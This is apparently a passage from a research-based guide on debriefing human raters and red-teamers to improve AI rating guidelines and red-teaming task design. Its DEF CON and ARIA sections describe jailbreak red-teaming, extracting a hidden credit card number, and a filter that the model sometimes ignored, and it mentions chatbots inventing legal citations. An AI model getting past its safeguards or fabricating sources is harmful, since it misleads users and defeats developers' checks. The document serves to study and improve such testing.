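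Structured discussion probably reduces the distortion. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups. Members shared more information when they saw the group as cooperative and when the discussion was structured, for example by an instruction to share what they knew or a format that ensured everyone took part. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of earlier research, adds that people are more likely to mention what only they know if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting.

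The evidence on whether participants should know each other is mixed. Neither Fern nor Asquith found a clear effect on the number of ideas. But in *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that when each member of a group had different clues to a crime, groups in which at least two people knew each other were the most likely to identify the right suspect. Strangers did best when everyone had all the evidence. Raters who work alone from home might therefore benefit from meeting once before the debriefing.

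The textbook chapter *Shared Information Bias* says that the bias is stronger when people want to reach a conclusion quickly, and strongest on matters of judgment, where the goal is to agree. Debriefings deal with matters of judgment, but raters do not have to choose a winner, so the leader can remove one reason to ignore unusual reports by never asking for a consensus. The leader can also begin with the problems that only one person wrote down, while there is plenty of time, and leave those that nine people wrote down until later, because they are unlikely to be forgotten.

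### Following the first opinions

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, even if by a single vote, and 43 of them chose that candidate. Among the groups that had to combine their information, the seven that chose candidate A all had at least two members who had favoured A from the start.

Deferring to earlier speakers can be reasonable for each person and still mislead the group. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, calls this an information cascade and gives the example of a financial bubble, in which traders buy an asset because they assume other buyers know something they don't.

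Suppose twelve raters consider whether a rule causes wrong labels, and each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time. If they speak in turn, there is a 9% chance that the first two are both wrong (0.3 × 0.3). A third rater whose own impression is right has then heard two people contradict it, and may reasonably defer to them. If so, the fourth hears three people agree, and the remaining raters never report their own impressions. If all twelve write down their answers before anyone speaks, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 4%.

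Repetition makes this worse. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes some of these failures to people's inability to discount arguments they have already heard. A third mention of a confusing response about knives feels like further evidence, although all three speakers may mean the same response. The note-taker can record the ID number of each response mentioned, so that the designer counts it only once.

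The most direct remedy for cascades is to have raters write down their views before anyone speaks. The leader can then ask someone with the less common view to begin. A show of hands doesn't work as well, because people can look around before raising theirs.

### Does discussion make raters more accurate?

Discussion can also correct mistakes. When Stasser and Titus's students had all read the full descriptions, the share who preferred the best candidate rose from 67% before discussion to 85% afterwards. Raters who have the guideline and the disputed response in front of them can likewise check one another's claims.

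*The GDN-CC Dataset* provides some evidence from AI work. Its raters divided citizens' contributions into statements, premises and proposed solutions. They met a third of the way through, and their median accuracy on these types then rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The mean rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, so the improvement was uneven. The study had no comparison group that worked without a meeting, so the effect of the meeting can't be separated from that of practice.

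*Cicero* (2018) compared paid online workers who argued with each other about difficult questions with workers who answered without arguing. Everyone then answered further questions alone. When the task was to extract relationships from sentences, such as where a person had lived, accuracy on the later questions was 66.7% for workers who had not argued, 69.3% for a third group who had been able to reconsider their answers, and 73.9% for workers who had argued. In a second task, based on the word-association game Codenames, accuracy was 46.7% without discussion and 52.0% with it.

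None of these differences was statistically significant. But the workers answered only four later questions in the first task and one in the second, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. In pilot tests, many workers reported that they "understood the task much better" after discussion. That feeling isn't reliable evidence of better understanding, because a group that settles on the wrong interpretation may feel the same.

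A good test also has to separate better understanding from pressure to agree. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) used different people for discussion and labelling. Forty workers discussed examples, and the researchers used those discussions to write guidelines on word similarity and toxic language. Other workers then labelled items with these guidelines, with added context, or with neither. Each condition had 25 people per topic. Because the labellers had not taken part in the discussions, the discussions could affect their labels only through the written guidelines. Designers of AI guidelines can do the same by having one group of raters attend the debriefing and another try the revised text.

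### Memorable cases and leaders' expectations

A rater who has labelled 400 responses may remember one that described a murder and forget 40 where it was unclear how to apply the rule on length. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When one person shares a vivid example with a group, it can skew everyone's sense of how common the problem is.

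The designer can correct for this by checking a random sample of the raters' work. Suppose twelve raters have labelled 4,800 different responses, and the rule on length causes trouble in 10% of them. A random sample of 100 will contain about ten of those responses, while the murder description has only a 2% chance of appearing. The designer should record how serious a problem is separately from how often it occurs.

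Group leaders can also distort reports by showing which answers they expect. Bischoping and Dykema note that even in one-to-one interviews, trained survey interviewers repeatedly gave respondents inappropriate feedback. A group leader has to watch more people and follow more conversation, which leaves less attention for controlling their own reactions.

Expectations can also affect the written summary. Nelson and Frontczak (1988) found that the choice of analyst had a moderate to large effect on the number and quality of ideas found in a focus-group transcript, while whether the participants knew each other had a small effect. Two people could therefore give the designer noticeably different lists of problems from the same debriefing recording.

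For an important guideline, two people should summarise the session separately, and at least one of them should not know which rules the designer suspects are faulty. The leader can also write down the expected findings beforehand. If either summary closely matches these expectations, the designer can check the recording to see whether the raters raised those problems themselves or only agreed when the leader suggested them.

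### Raters' reasons to keep quiet

Some raters remember a problem but decide not to mention it, because admitting confusion could cost them money. For *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did nine months of fieldwork in China and documented how clients' demands for accuracy harmed workers' health and finances. Harvey and colleagues cite this study when discussing managers who refused to pay for labels with low agreement.

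A rater under such a manager has good reason to choose the label that colleagues will probably choose, however they read the guideline themselves. Agreement then rises, and the designer loses the clearest sign that the guideline is ambiguous. One worker quoted in Zhang and colleagues' earlier conference paper said, "Accuracy means meeting clients' requirements." In the workflow they describe, a rater's labels go to a reviewer, then to a quality inspector and finally to the client's staff. Work that fails a check can go back for revision, so a rater who admits to being unsure about a label may risk having it sent back.

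Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, reproduce task instructions that promise a "high paying job" to people who give accurate responses and warn that others will lose access to it. Another set of instructions covers laser scans of streets, in which faulty data sometimes makes stationary objects slide around. Workers have to cancel tasks with this fault and receive nothing for them, so a worker who correctly recognises an impossible item is not paid for the time spent finding the fault.

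People who write evaluation items face a different temptation, which is to keep quiet about flaws in their own questions. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a contributor describes writing mathematics questions for a company that trains AI models. Writers earn nothing for a question that the model answers correctly too quickly. But a model may also fail because a question is ambiguous, and a writer who points this out can lose money. Other mathematicians have to approve each question, which offers some protection, though they earn $25 an hour, half the advertised rate for writing.

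Hourly pay, such as the €25 that *The GDN-CC Dataset*'s raters earned, compensates raters for the time they spend reporting problems. *Judgment Sieve* offered workers $20 for an hour of discussion and a $4 bonus for taking part more than the task required. Such a bonus may also encourage people to talk when they have nothing to add, so a flat payment is probably safer for a debriefing. Raters should earn as much for choosing "cannot judge" as for any other label, with spot checks to catch people who choose it to save effort.

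Managers can help by not rejecting any work for low agreement until the designer has read the reports. The reports should go to someone who does not assess the raters. Removing names is not always enough, because a response's number can identify who labelled it. The note-taker can keep these numbers in a separate file for the designer and give managers only a description of the problem. Researchers have not tested these precautions in debriefings, but raters have little reason to be candid without them.

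### Three written reports and ten endorsements

Suppose twelve raters have used a guideline that includes the rule "Mark a response down if its information is out of date." Before the debriefing, each fills in a form that lists every rule, and three report trouble with this one because they could not see when the user had asked the question. In the session, one of the three describes a response that gave last year's tax allowance, which would have been correct if the user had asked last year. The leader asks who thinks the rule is a problem, and ten raters raise their hands, including the original three.

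The written reports give the better estimate of how common the problem is, because the raters made them without hearing each other. Three of the twelve raters, or 25%, reported it. The estimate is rough because the group is so small. If the twelve were a random sample of a large workforce, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57%. The estimate is also probably too low, because raters who forgot the problem, or never realised that the date mattered, would have left that part of the form blank.

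Ten of the twelve people (83%) supported the complaint, but that figure does not measure how many had the problem. Some of the seven new supporters may have remembered a real case when they heard about the tax allowance. Others may only think that the rule could cause trouble, or may not want to disagree with their colleagues. Their support still suggests that people who use the rule find the complaint plausible and that the forms may have missed some cases.

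The leader can find out more by asking everyone to write down, without talking, the number of a response in which the missing date affected their label. Suppose the original three raters and four others can each name one. The designer opens the four new responses and finds that the date matters in two, while the other two contain information that was never true. If the original three reports also hold up, at least five of the twelve raters (42%) have had the problem.

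Even with this figure, the designer does not know how many labels are affected. The five raters may have handled nearly all the questions about tax and prices, or each may have seen only one such question. To find out, the designer can draw 200 labelled responses at random and count those whose label depends on the date of the question. If there are 14, the problem affects about 7% of the labels, and showing raters the date would be worth the small effort.

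## What can red-teamers reveal about the design of red-teaming tasks?

Designing a red-teaming task involves more decisions than designing a rating guideline. Besides defining harm, the designer chooses what kind of attacker the red-teamer should imitate, which tools and how much time to allow, how to award points or money, and what evidence to accept. A poor choice can waste the red-teamers' effort or make an AI system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

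The table applies these choices to the earlier example, in which a red-teamer has at most ten messages to get an assistant to explain how to pick a lock.

| Part of the task | What a red-teamer might notice | What to ask in a debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | The winning reply contained nothing that a library book on locks would leave out | "Which of your successes seemed harmless? What seemed harmful but didn't count?" |
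| Assumed attacker | A tenant locked out at midnight would send the same message as a burglar | "Who did you imagine you were, and what did that person want?" |
| Tools | The test accepts only text, but real users can send a photograph of the lock | "What did you want to try that the software wouldn't let you do?" |
| Time limit | The assistant gave the explanation in its eleventh message | "What did you give up because you were running out of time or messages?" |
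| Scoring | Five easy locks earned more than one difficult lock | "What would you have done if nobody had been keeping score?" |
| Rule for accepting a finding | The request worked once in 20 attempts, and the judge accepted that one transcript | "How did you decide that you had enough evidence? Which rejected finding would you still want someone to fix?" |

### Two exercises at DEF CON

The best-documented examples come from DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers there tried to make leading language models produce harmful content, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

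Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*, a blog post by an artist who exhibited in the same room, describes the rules. People queued for a laptop, and each had 50 minutes alone with several models under code names. They chose from a list of tasks, such as getting a model to write misinformation or reveal an invented credit card number that the organisers had hidden. Players who thought they had succeeded could send the transcript to a human validator for points. Beginners' tasks earned about 20 points, and harder ones more. A leaderboard showed the scores, and the top players won prizes.

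The 2024 exercise had a different format, which *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes from the organisers' side. Participants tested a single system that combined OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a model meant to filter out harmful requests and replies. They wrote "flaw reports" arguing that the system contradicted a claim in its model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how it should behave. The organisers had deliberately made these claims too ambitious to be true. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety, judged whether each problem was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model card. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

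CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University that attended both events, notes that the organisers also raised the standard of proof. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad replies. CSET considers this a step in the right direction. Neither CSET nor McGregor and colleagues attribute the new format to feedback from the 2023 participants.

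### Time limits and points

Cybernetic Forests argues that the 2023 rules rewarded speed and familiar attacks, although the main reason to gather thousands of hackers was to find new ones. For example, a player who finishes a 20-point task every five minutes would earn 160 points in 40 minutes. An original attack that takes the same 40 minutes and has a one-in-four chance of working would have to be worth 640 points to earn as much on average.

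The leaderboard also had a loophole, because the system treated people as new players each time they came back for another session. They could work out their attacks in earlier sessions, then repeat them all quickly under a new name. Cybernetic Forests reports that people did this, so a high score could reflect a willingness to queue again as well as skill.

The post suggests dropping the time limit and letting small groups work together on one new attack, though it notes that such groups might have found nothing. It is one attendee's reading of the rules, written before the organisers had published any results. It explains what the scoring encouraged but can't show how many players changed their plans as a result. The organisers could have found out by debriefing players as they left their laptops and asking which ideas they had dropped. Transcripts can't show this because they don't record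 attacks that players decided not to try.

### What counts as harm, and who might cause it

In 2024, the judges often had to decide for themselves what counted as harmful. McGregor and colleagues explain that whether a reply was harmful could depend on the user's intent, and that refusing might be wrong if the user had a good reason to ask. Laws and customs also differ, so a depiction of a religious figure may be taboo in one country and celebrated in another. CSET found that people's judgments of harm were still "deeply subjective", which is one reason the judges had to read every report themselves.

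Red-teamers from different backgrounds can point out harms that are missing from the designer's list. Cybernetic Forests reports that in 2023 the researcher Avijit Ghosh pointed out that at least one model did not recognise the Indian caste system as a source of discrimination. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, cite the criticism that testing within a company favours the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name. They describe an exercise in late 2024, run with a Singapore government agency, that looked for bias across nine countries and languages.

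Many harms do not involve an attacker. McGregor and colleagues mention two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The lawyers weren't trying to break anything, so a red-teamer told to imitate a criminal would probably never think of their request. But most of the 2024 reports concerned ways around the safeguards, which hackers are used to looking for. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, and one who worked on responsible AI told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

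The same interviews show that red-teamers disagree about what the job is. A cybersecurity specialist said people in that field resent the use of "red-teaming" for tests of fairness and ethics. Another said their job had been to tell an organisation it needed a risk assessment, and that attacking models was not the point. Someone with this background may notice that a company has no process for handling complaints, but have nowhere to record it because the task collects only bad replies. The discussion leader can ask red-teamers about problems they noticed that would not appear in a transcript.

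### Missing tools and missing information

The organisers of the 2024 exercise had three months to plan it, so they combined four existing pieces of software. They intended the simplest interface as a warm-up before participants submitted data through code, but most people used only that interface, and the judges had to work out how to accept evidence from it. Participants also lacked tools for running large numbers of attacks automatically. They could not label each reply as, say, safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgments in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues call a labelling feature the most powerful addition the organisers could make. The software's automatic scoring caused more confusion than benefit.

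While processing the reports, the judges discovered a more serious problem. WildGuard's connection to OLMo was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many of the reported flaws therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models. Because participants could see the bad replies but not their cause, a designer who reads such reports should check the test's settings before blaming the model.

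In another case, a participant with a background in policy research noticed that the model card implied that OLMo could support any common use, and showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Other documentation for OLMo already ruled out legal advice, but the organisers had not given it to participants. The panel added the exclusion to the model card during the event. Because the judges were measuring flaws against the model card, the red-teamer's report had led to a change in the instrument.

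### Which findings to accept

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a prompt 2% of the time. A red-teamer who sends the prompt 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). That transcript looks the same as one from a model that fails every time. The 2024 organisers reduced this problem by logging every prompt and reply, so participants could not report only the failures. A 2% failure rate may still be unacceptable, because the model would give about 2,000 harmful replies if users sent the prompt 100,000 times. Designers should therefore set a stricter threshold for more serious harms.

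The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. As with raters, a mistake this common points to a problem with the instructions. McGregor and colleagues say that the organisers deliberately gave little direction, to encourage creative reports, and that many participants struggled to understand what an acceptable report looked like. The judges ended up running something like a help desk, and volunteers helped participants make their case.

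The organisers also changed the rules during the event. One participant, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel rejected his single-prompt attacks. The panel then introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and kept $500 awards for systematic failures. This encouraged people to mass-produce jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped giving $50 awards for jailbreaks, which frustrated the engineer again. After several conversations with the judges, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. Including his smaller awards, he won $2,350. The judges believe he would have given up without the early payments and would not have improved his evidence without the later restriction.

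These changes probably helped, but they also meant that a report worth $50 on Saturday could be worth nothing on Sunday. Anyone comparing the two days' findings has to account for the new rules as well as the participants' extra practice and coaching. A small trial with ten hackers a month earlier might have exposed the confusion about evidence, and McGregor and colleagues recommend more user testing before such an event.

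They also suggest publishing successful reports as examples, but participants may copy them. In the 2023 exercise, the organisers supplied a list of known attacks and, in Cybernetic Forests' view, the rules then encouraged people to use them. Designers can reduce this risk by using examples on a subject outside the exercise. A sample report showing that a model miscounts the letters in a word in 31 of 40 attempts would show participants how much evidence they need without suggesting what to attack.

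Little of this evidence comes directly from red-teamers. The judges reported the participants' frustrations in 2024, and people who had been turned down might have described the same conversations less favourably. Cybernetic Forests gives one observer's opinion, and Singh and colleagues' interviews cover red-teaming in general. None of these accounts compares a task before and after red-teamers' feedback with the same people, model and rewards.

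### Feedback in NIST's ARIA programme

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has planned a more regular way of collecting feedback, though it applies mainly to the raters who judge red-teamers' conversations. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests AI applications with scripted prompts, red-teamers and ordinary users. Raters, whom NIST calls annotators, then examine the conversations. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, set out the process in five steps:

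1. Raters study the scenarios, the criteria and example answers, and have to pass a test.
2. They answer questions about each conversation, including whether the application broke its rules. An application can break them by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, so one that refuses everything also fails.
3. Raters comment on the questions and the process, and meet regularly to discuss difficult cases. NIST collects what they say and uses it to decide on refinements.
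4. Senior raters check a sample of the work.
5. NIST keeps a continuous record of the process, including how it chose and assigned the raters.

The third step resembles a repeated group debriefing. Disagreements between raters go to a formal review aimed at consensus. If the review doesn't produce one, NIST keeps the different answers separate instead of taking a majority vote. This preserves only the disagreements that survive the review, so the reviewers should first record each rater's original interpretation.

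NIST also sought outside views on its training examples. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* presents a workshop exercise that gathered different opinions on what makes a good example for the raters' instructions, and NIST vetted the results.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Seven raters made 1,582 sets of judgments on 508 conversations. The report's appendices (NIST, 2025) give two sets of answers on whether an application broke its rules. Before calibration, the step in which raters align their judgments, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The calibrated answers were 49 yes and 218 no. The share of yes among the definite answers fell from 29% to 18%, but the calibrated table has far fewer answers, so the fall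 could come from a different mix of conversations or from the way NIST combined the raters' answers. The 111 uncertain answers would be a good starting point for a debriefing, because the number alone doesn't show whether the raters lacked information or couldn't interpret the question.

After each scenario, red-teamers in the pilot filled in a questionnaire about how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, whether they had changed their strategy and whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario. The last question is a good way to find gaps in a definition of harm. Red-teamers also reported how often it was obvious that an attack had succeeded, which could reveal an unclear rule. But the instructions for this question told people who were unsure to answer "Rarely", so that answer could mean either that they were unsure about the question or that violations were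 hard to recognise. No question covered whether the instructions made sense or the scoring was fair.

The red-teamers might also have had opinions about the scenarios. In one, their task was to make a meal planner ignore a user's dietary requirements, as a stand-in for risks of personalised AI such as harmful bias. A recipe containing nuts is easy to recognise as a violation, but bias may be visible only when someone compares replies to many different users. A red-teamer who has looked for both could tell the designer whether success at one is a good predictor of success at the other.

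In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) turned the pilot's results into risk scores. From the red-teamers' questionnaires, they used only the number of successful attacks and the relevance of the application's replies. They suggest future versions may benefit from closer coordination with the questionnaire's designers. In September 2026, NIST published a manual on the components of ARIA-style evaluations, so other organisations may soon face the same design choices.

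An exercise that followed the pilot came closer to asking red-teamers about the task itself. At the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, Kennedy and colleagues' red-teamers attacked office software in six risk categories from a NIST framework. Their second assignment was to assess how useful the framework was for red-teaming each category. The 2025 paper describes this assignment but does not report the red-teamers' verdicts, so other designers can copy the idea but can't learn for which categories the red-teamers found the framework useful.

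### Whom to invite to a debriefing

Raters often judge the same responses, so a designer can ask how many of them had trouble with a particular one. Red-teamers choose their own approaches, so two people with the same task may never see similar replies. If only one of ten red-teamers reports a problem with a rule, the other nine may not have needed to use it. The red-team leader should therefore ask how many people attempted something the rule covered before asking how many had trouble with it.

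Rewards also affect what red-teamers complain about. Someone who won $500 for a doubtful finding has little reason to say the judge was too generous, while someone whose report was rejected has reason to blame the rules. A group should include both, and the designer should compare their accounts with the transcripts. The person who judged the reports should not lead the session.

Choosing only the best performers would make the problem worse. The organisers chose the red-teamers at CAMLIS from the 30 highest scorers among the 457 people who enrolled in the ARIA exercise. Skilled attackers are well suited to finding weaknesses in software, but they have already shown that they can succeed under the existing rules. To learn whether a task is confusing, the organisers should also invite people who scored nothing or left early. Greenberg and colleagues' scores draw on questionnaires from 51 red-teamers,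 far fewer than the number enrolled. A questionnaire at the end would miss anyone who dropped out because they could not understand the task.

Competitors may also keep useful discoveries to themselves until the prizes are final. An organiser who needs feedback midway can hold short private interviews about the rules and save the group discussion until the competition is over.

### Secrecy and distress

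Red-teamers who work for AI companies may have signed non-disclosure agreements, which Gillespie and colleagues warn can stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies also publish little about their methods. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) used public reports to examine six exercises, mostly from industry, and notes that companies don't disclose everything they do. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from public events like DEF CON, even though a volunteer with 50 minutes may have quite different complaints from a salaried tester with six weeks.

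Before a debriefing, the organisers should get written confirmation of what participants can discuss and with whom. An outside leader may need to sign the same agreement as the participants. If the participants come from rival contractors, the organisers may have to hold separate sessions.

A record of the session can be dangerous too, because a detailed account of a successful attack may help someone repeat it. McGregor and colleagues raise this concern about publishing flaws before a developer has fixed them. The note-taker can avoid most of the problem by keeping two records. The first is open to everyone who works on the task and describes the fault in it, for example "The judge rejected a finding because the rules did not cover advice given in two separate replies." The second contains the conversation's ID number and is available only to the few people who need to look up the transcript.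 It is safer not to record audio unless the group can discuss the rules without describing the attacks.

Some red-teamers spend their days prompting models to describe violence, abuse or self-harm. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with moderating social media, where companies overlooked the effects on workers for too long. Their essay draws on earlier research, so it gives good reasons for concern but doesn't measure how many red-teamers are harmed. They add that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that asking people from marginalised groups to describe their own mistreatment can easily become exploitative.

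Attendance should therefore be voluntary, with the same pay for those who decline, and supervisors should not see who came. The invitation should list the subjects so that people can decide in advance. Raters need to see the responses they labelled, but a red-teamer can usually explain that a category was too narrow without rereading the conversation. The leader should show a disturbing transcript only to people who agree to see it. If the organisers want to know whether a definition of hate speech leaves out insults against a particular group, they can ask members of that group to comment on the wording without asking for personal experiences.

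When attendance is voluntary, the people most upset by the work may stay away, and they may know that a task exposes red-teamers to far more harmful material than necessary. An anonymous form gives them another way to report this. It could include the question "At what point did you have enough evidence, and how much longer did the task require you to continue?" If several people say that three examples would have been enough but the rules required 20, the designer can ask the judges whether they ever needed the other 17.

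## How do raters' reports become better rating guidelines?

A debriefing gives a guideline's designer a list of problems and some guesses about their causes. To turn these into better instructions, the designer has to change the text and then check that people who read the new version apply it as intended. The work goes through six steps:

1. Several raters label the same pilot responses without talking to one another.
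2. The designer picks out responses that they labelled differently, plus a few on which they agreed.
3. The raters meet and explain their labels.
4. The designer works out why the labels differed, for example by sorting the cases into the five sources of bad labels.
5. The designer changes a rule, adds an example or leaves the text alone.
6. Raters label new responses independently with the revised text.

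The second step includes some responses that received identical labels, because two annotators may choose the same class while relying on different definitions in the guideline (*Let Guidelines Guide You*, 2024). For example, two raters might both mark a response as harmful, one because it insults the user and the other because it gives dangerous medical advice. If the designer later narrows the rule on insults, their labels will differ. Asking raters to note which rule they applied makes such cases easy to find.

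The fifth step includes the option of leaving the guidelines unchanged, because an extra rule doesn't help when a rater was tired or a response was cut off halfway.

The last step requires new responses because raters can agree on individual cases without agreeing on a general rule. Suppose two raters label 60 responses, agree on 36, and discuss the other 24 until they reach a decision on each. If they then label the same 60 again, they may agree on every one, even if they would still agree on only 60% of new responses.

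### One rule, three readings

In the invented debriefing, raters split into two groups over how to read the guideline "Mark a response as harmful if it could help someone injure another person". Suppose a second session reveals a third group, who judge what the user seems to want. One rater from each group then labels three responses.

| Response | Rater A: any possible misuse | Rater B: help beyond a safety warning | Rater C: what the user seems to want |
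|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaning guide warns readers never to mix bleach with ammonia | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| A user who is writing a thriller gets working instructions for disabling a car's brakes | Harmful | Harmful | Not harmful |
| A user who wants to poison a neighbour learns only that many household products are toxic | Harmful | Not harmful | Harmful |

Any two of these raters agree on one response in three. A majority vote would mark the brake instructions and the reply about toxic products as harmful, but not the cleaning guide. No single reading produces that combination, so a designer who relied on the vote would have labels that followed no consistent rule.

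The designer has to choose a reading by asking what the labels are for. If they will train a filter that blocks dangerous replies, Rater A's reading would block cleaning guides, and Rater C's would give brake instructions to anyone who claimed to be a novelist. The designer therefore adopts Rater B's reading and writes:

"Mark a response as harmful if it explains how to injure another person or gives details that would make this easier. A warning about a danger is not harmful unless the response also explains how to cause the danger on purpose. Judge only the response, whatever the user seems to want."

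The designer adds a borderline example in two versions. In the first, labelled "not harmful", the cleaning guide warns about the fumes. In the second, labelled "harmful", the guide also explains how to produce as much of the gas as possible. The versions differ by one sentence, so raters can see what changes the label. An extreme example, such as a recipe for a bomb, would be much less useful because all three raters would have labelled it the same way from the start.

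Rater C was paying attention to whether users said they intended to hurt someone, which a company may still want to know. The designer can add a separate yes-or-no question to record this without affecting the harm label.

### Discussion between the same two raters

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, handled one disagreement between raters in a similar way. Two fifth-year medical students rated AI-generated summaries of clinical trials, written for the general public. They scored each summary from 1 to 4 on how accurately it described the patients, the treatment, the alternative it was compared with, and the outcomes measured, and they gave a reason for every score. A summary can leave out a trial's minor outcomes without misleading anyone, so the researchers had the students record in a separate tag whether it mentioned every outcome. This improved agreement on the accuracy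 of the outcomes. Agreement on the tag itself was only moderate (kappa = 0.44), so some of the disagreement had probably moved to the tag, where it did less damage.

The students first rated 30 summaries and often disagreed. The researchers made the instructions clearer and more detailed, and the students rated those summaries again along with 30 new ones. Agreement improved, but the students still differed substantially over patients and outcomes. The researchers then showed them the cases they disagreed on most and asked them to reach a consensus. The students independently revised their earlier scores and rated 15 more summaries without discussing them.

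On those 15 summaries, kappa was 0.56 for patients, 0.80 for treatments, 0.73 for alternatives and 0.60 for outcomes. On all 75, it was 0.47, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.56, respectively. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the discussion improved agreement.

Fifteen summaries are too few to support that conclusion. The researchers used a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible scores, or 0.25 for a four-point scale. If the students agree on one more summary, kappa rises by (1/15) / 0.75, or about 0.09. The differences for patients, alternatives and outcomes therefore each equal the effect of agreeing on about one more summary or less, and the difference for treatments equals the effect of about two.

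The comparison also has no clear baseline, because the researchers do not report kappa for the first 30 summaries, and the 75 include the final 15. The design does show that two people could agree fairly well on cases they had not discussed, so they had learned more than the verdicts on particular cases. It can't separate the effects of the clearer instructions, the discussion and the practice, or show whether a third medical student, given only the instructions, would have agreed with them.

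### Ten weeks with the same raters

A project that included Jigsaw, a Google unit, involved raters much more closely. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 11,973 comments from news sites, labelled for qualities such as curiosity, respect and moral outrage. They hired two groups of four raters through a staffing agency after interviews in which candidates explained their reasoning aloud as they labelled examples. The raters worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks.

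Each group had three training sessions of 90 minutes. In each one, the raters labelled examples independently, then discussed where they agreed and disagreed. The researchers used this feedback to rewrite their definitions, which came from social science and were hard to apply to real comments. After training, they stopped changing the definitions. A researcher then met each group every week to go over its agreement figures and discuss difficult comments. The figures showed which qualities the raters disagreed about most, but the researchers needed the discussions to find out why.

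Schmer-Galunder and colleagues report that their method produced higher agreement than traditional annotation, in which people work alone. But their raters, unlike typical online workers, had passed an interview, earned an hourly wage, received training and met every week. One group also got a raise from $15 to $18 an hour, partly because its agreement was good, and raters who notice that agreement is rewarded have a reason to agree with one another.

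The weekly meetings continued after the definitions were final. If a group decided in its fourth week that sarcastic praise does not count as respect, its members would agree more often from then on, but the definition of respect would stay the same, so anyone who used it later would have to rediscover the problem.

Two smaller studies in the project provide better evidence about the wording. The researchers ran these pilots before hiring the raters, with 40 online workers in each, and refined the definitions in between. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and also suits ratings of intensity. Alpha improved for almost all the concepts they tested, from a range of 0.09 to 0.25 in the first pilot to a range of 0.12 to 0.43 in the second, though even the highest value was still low. These workers had no weekly meetings where they could develop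 shared habits, so the new definitions are a more likely explanation for the improvement, although easier posts in the second pilot could also have raised the scores.

### Agreement that stays inside the group

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when separate teams each try to raise the agreement between their own members' ratings. Six pairs of researchers scored the same chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on three qualities, starting from the same brief definitions. The qualities were appropriateness (how well a reply suited the conversation), information content (how much it conveyed) and humanlikeness (how plausibly a person could have written it).

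The members of each pair scored 50 replies independently, then discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes in a recorded session. Two pairs, Groups 1 and 2, scored the same 50 again in a new order and repeated this until their average kappa passed 0.7, then moved on to 50 new replies. The other four pairs got new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

Agreement in Groups 1 and 2 dropped when the raters moved to new replies, and it passed 0.7 again only after they had discussed those replies too. Researchers often treat a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 as good enough to publish a dataset. Here, part of the score came from raters remembering what they had decided about particular replies.

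The pairs also invented different rules. For information content, Group 1 scored how specific a reply was, while Group 2 counted its sentences and checked its facts. Groups 3 and 6 looked for new information in the reply alone. Groups 4 and 5 considered the conversation too, and gave at least a 3 to a relevant reply that added nothing new. Groups 3 and 6 also ignored the conversation when they judged humanlikeness, so a reply that repeated the other speaker's words could score well, whereas Groups 4 and 5 marked such replies down. Researchers therefore agreed less with members of other pairs than with their own partners, except on appropriateness, which they all understood in much the same way.

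Lee and colleagues compare these rules to common law, in which judges in each country build up their own precedents. A pair that had decided how to treat "I'm sure you do!" would treat similar replies the same way. Each decision made sense within the pair, but six pairs using the same definitions ended up measuring different things.

Each pair then wrote down its guideline, and paid online workers used the guidelines to score 400 replies. The workers had first passed a trial in which their average kappa with the researchers exceeded 0.7. The table shows how well workers with the same guideline agreed with one another.

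| Guideline written by | Did the pair reach 0.7? | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
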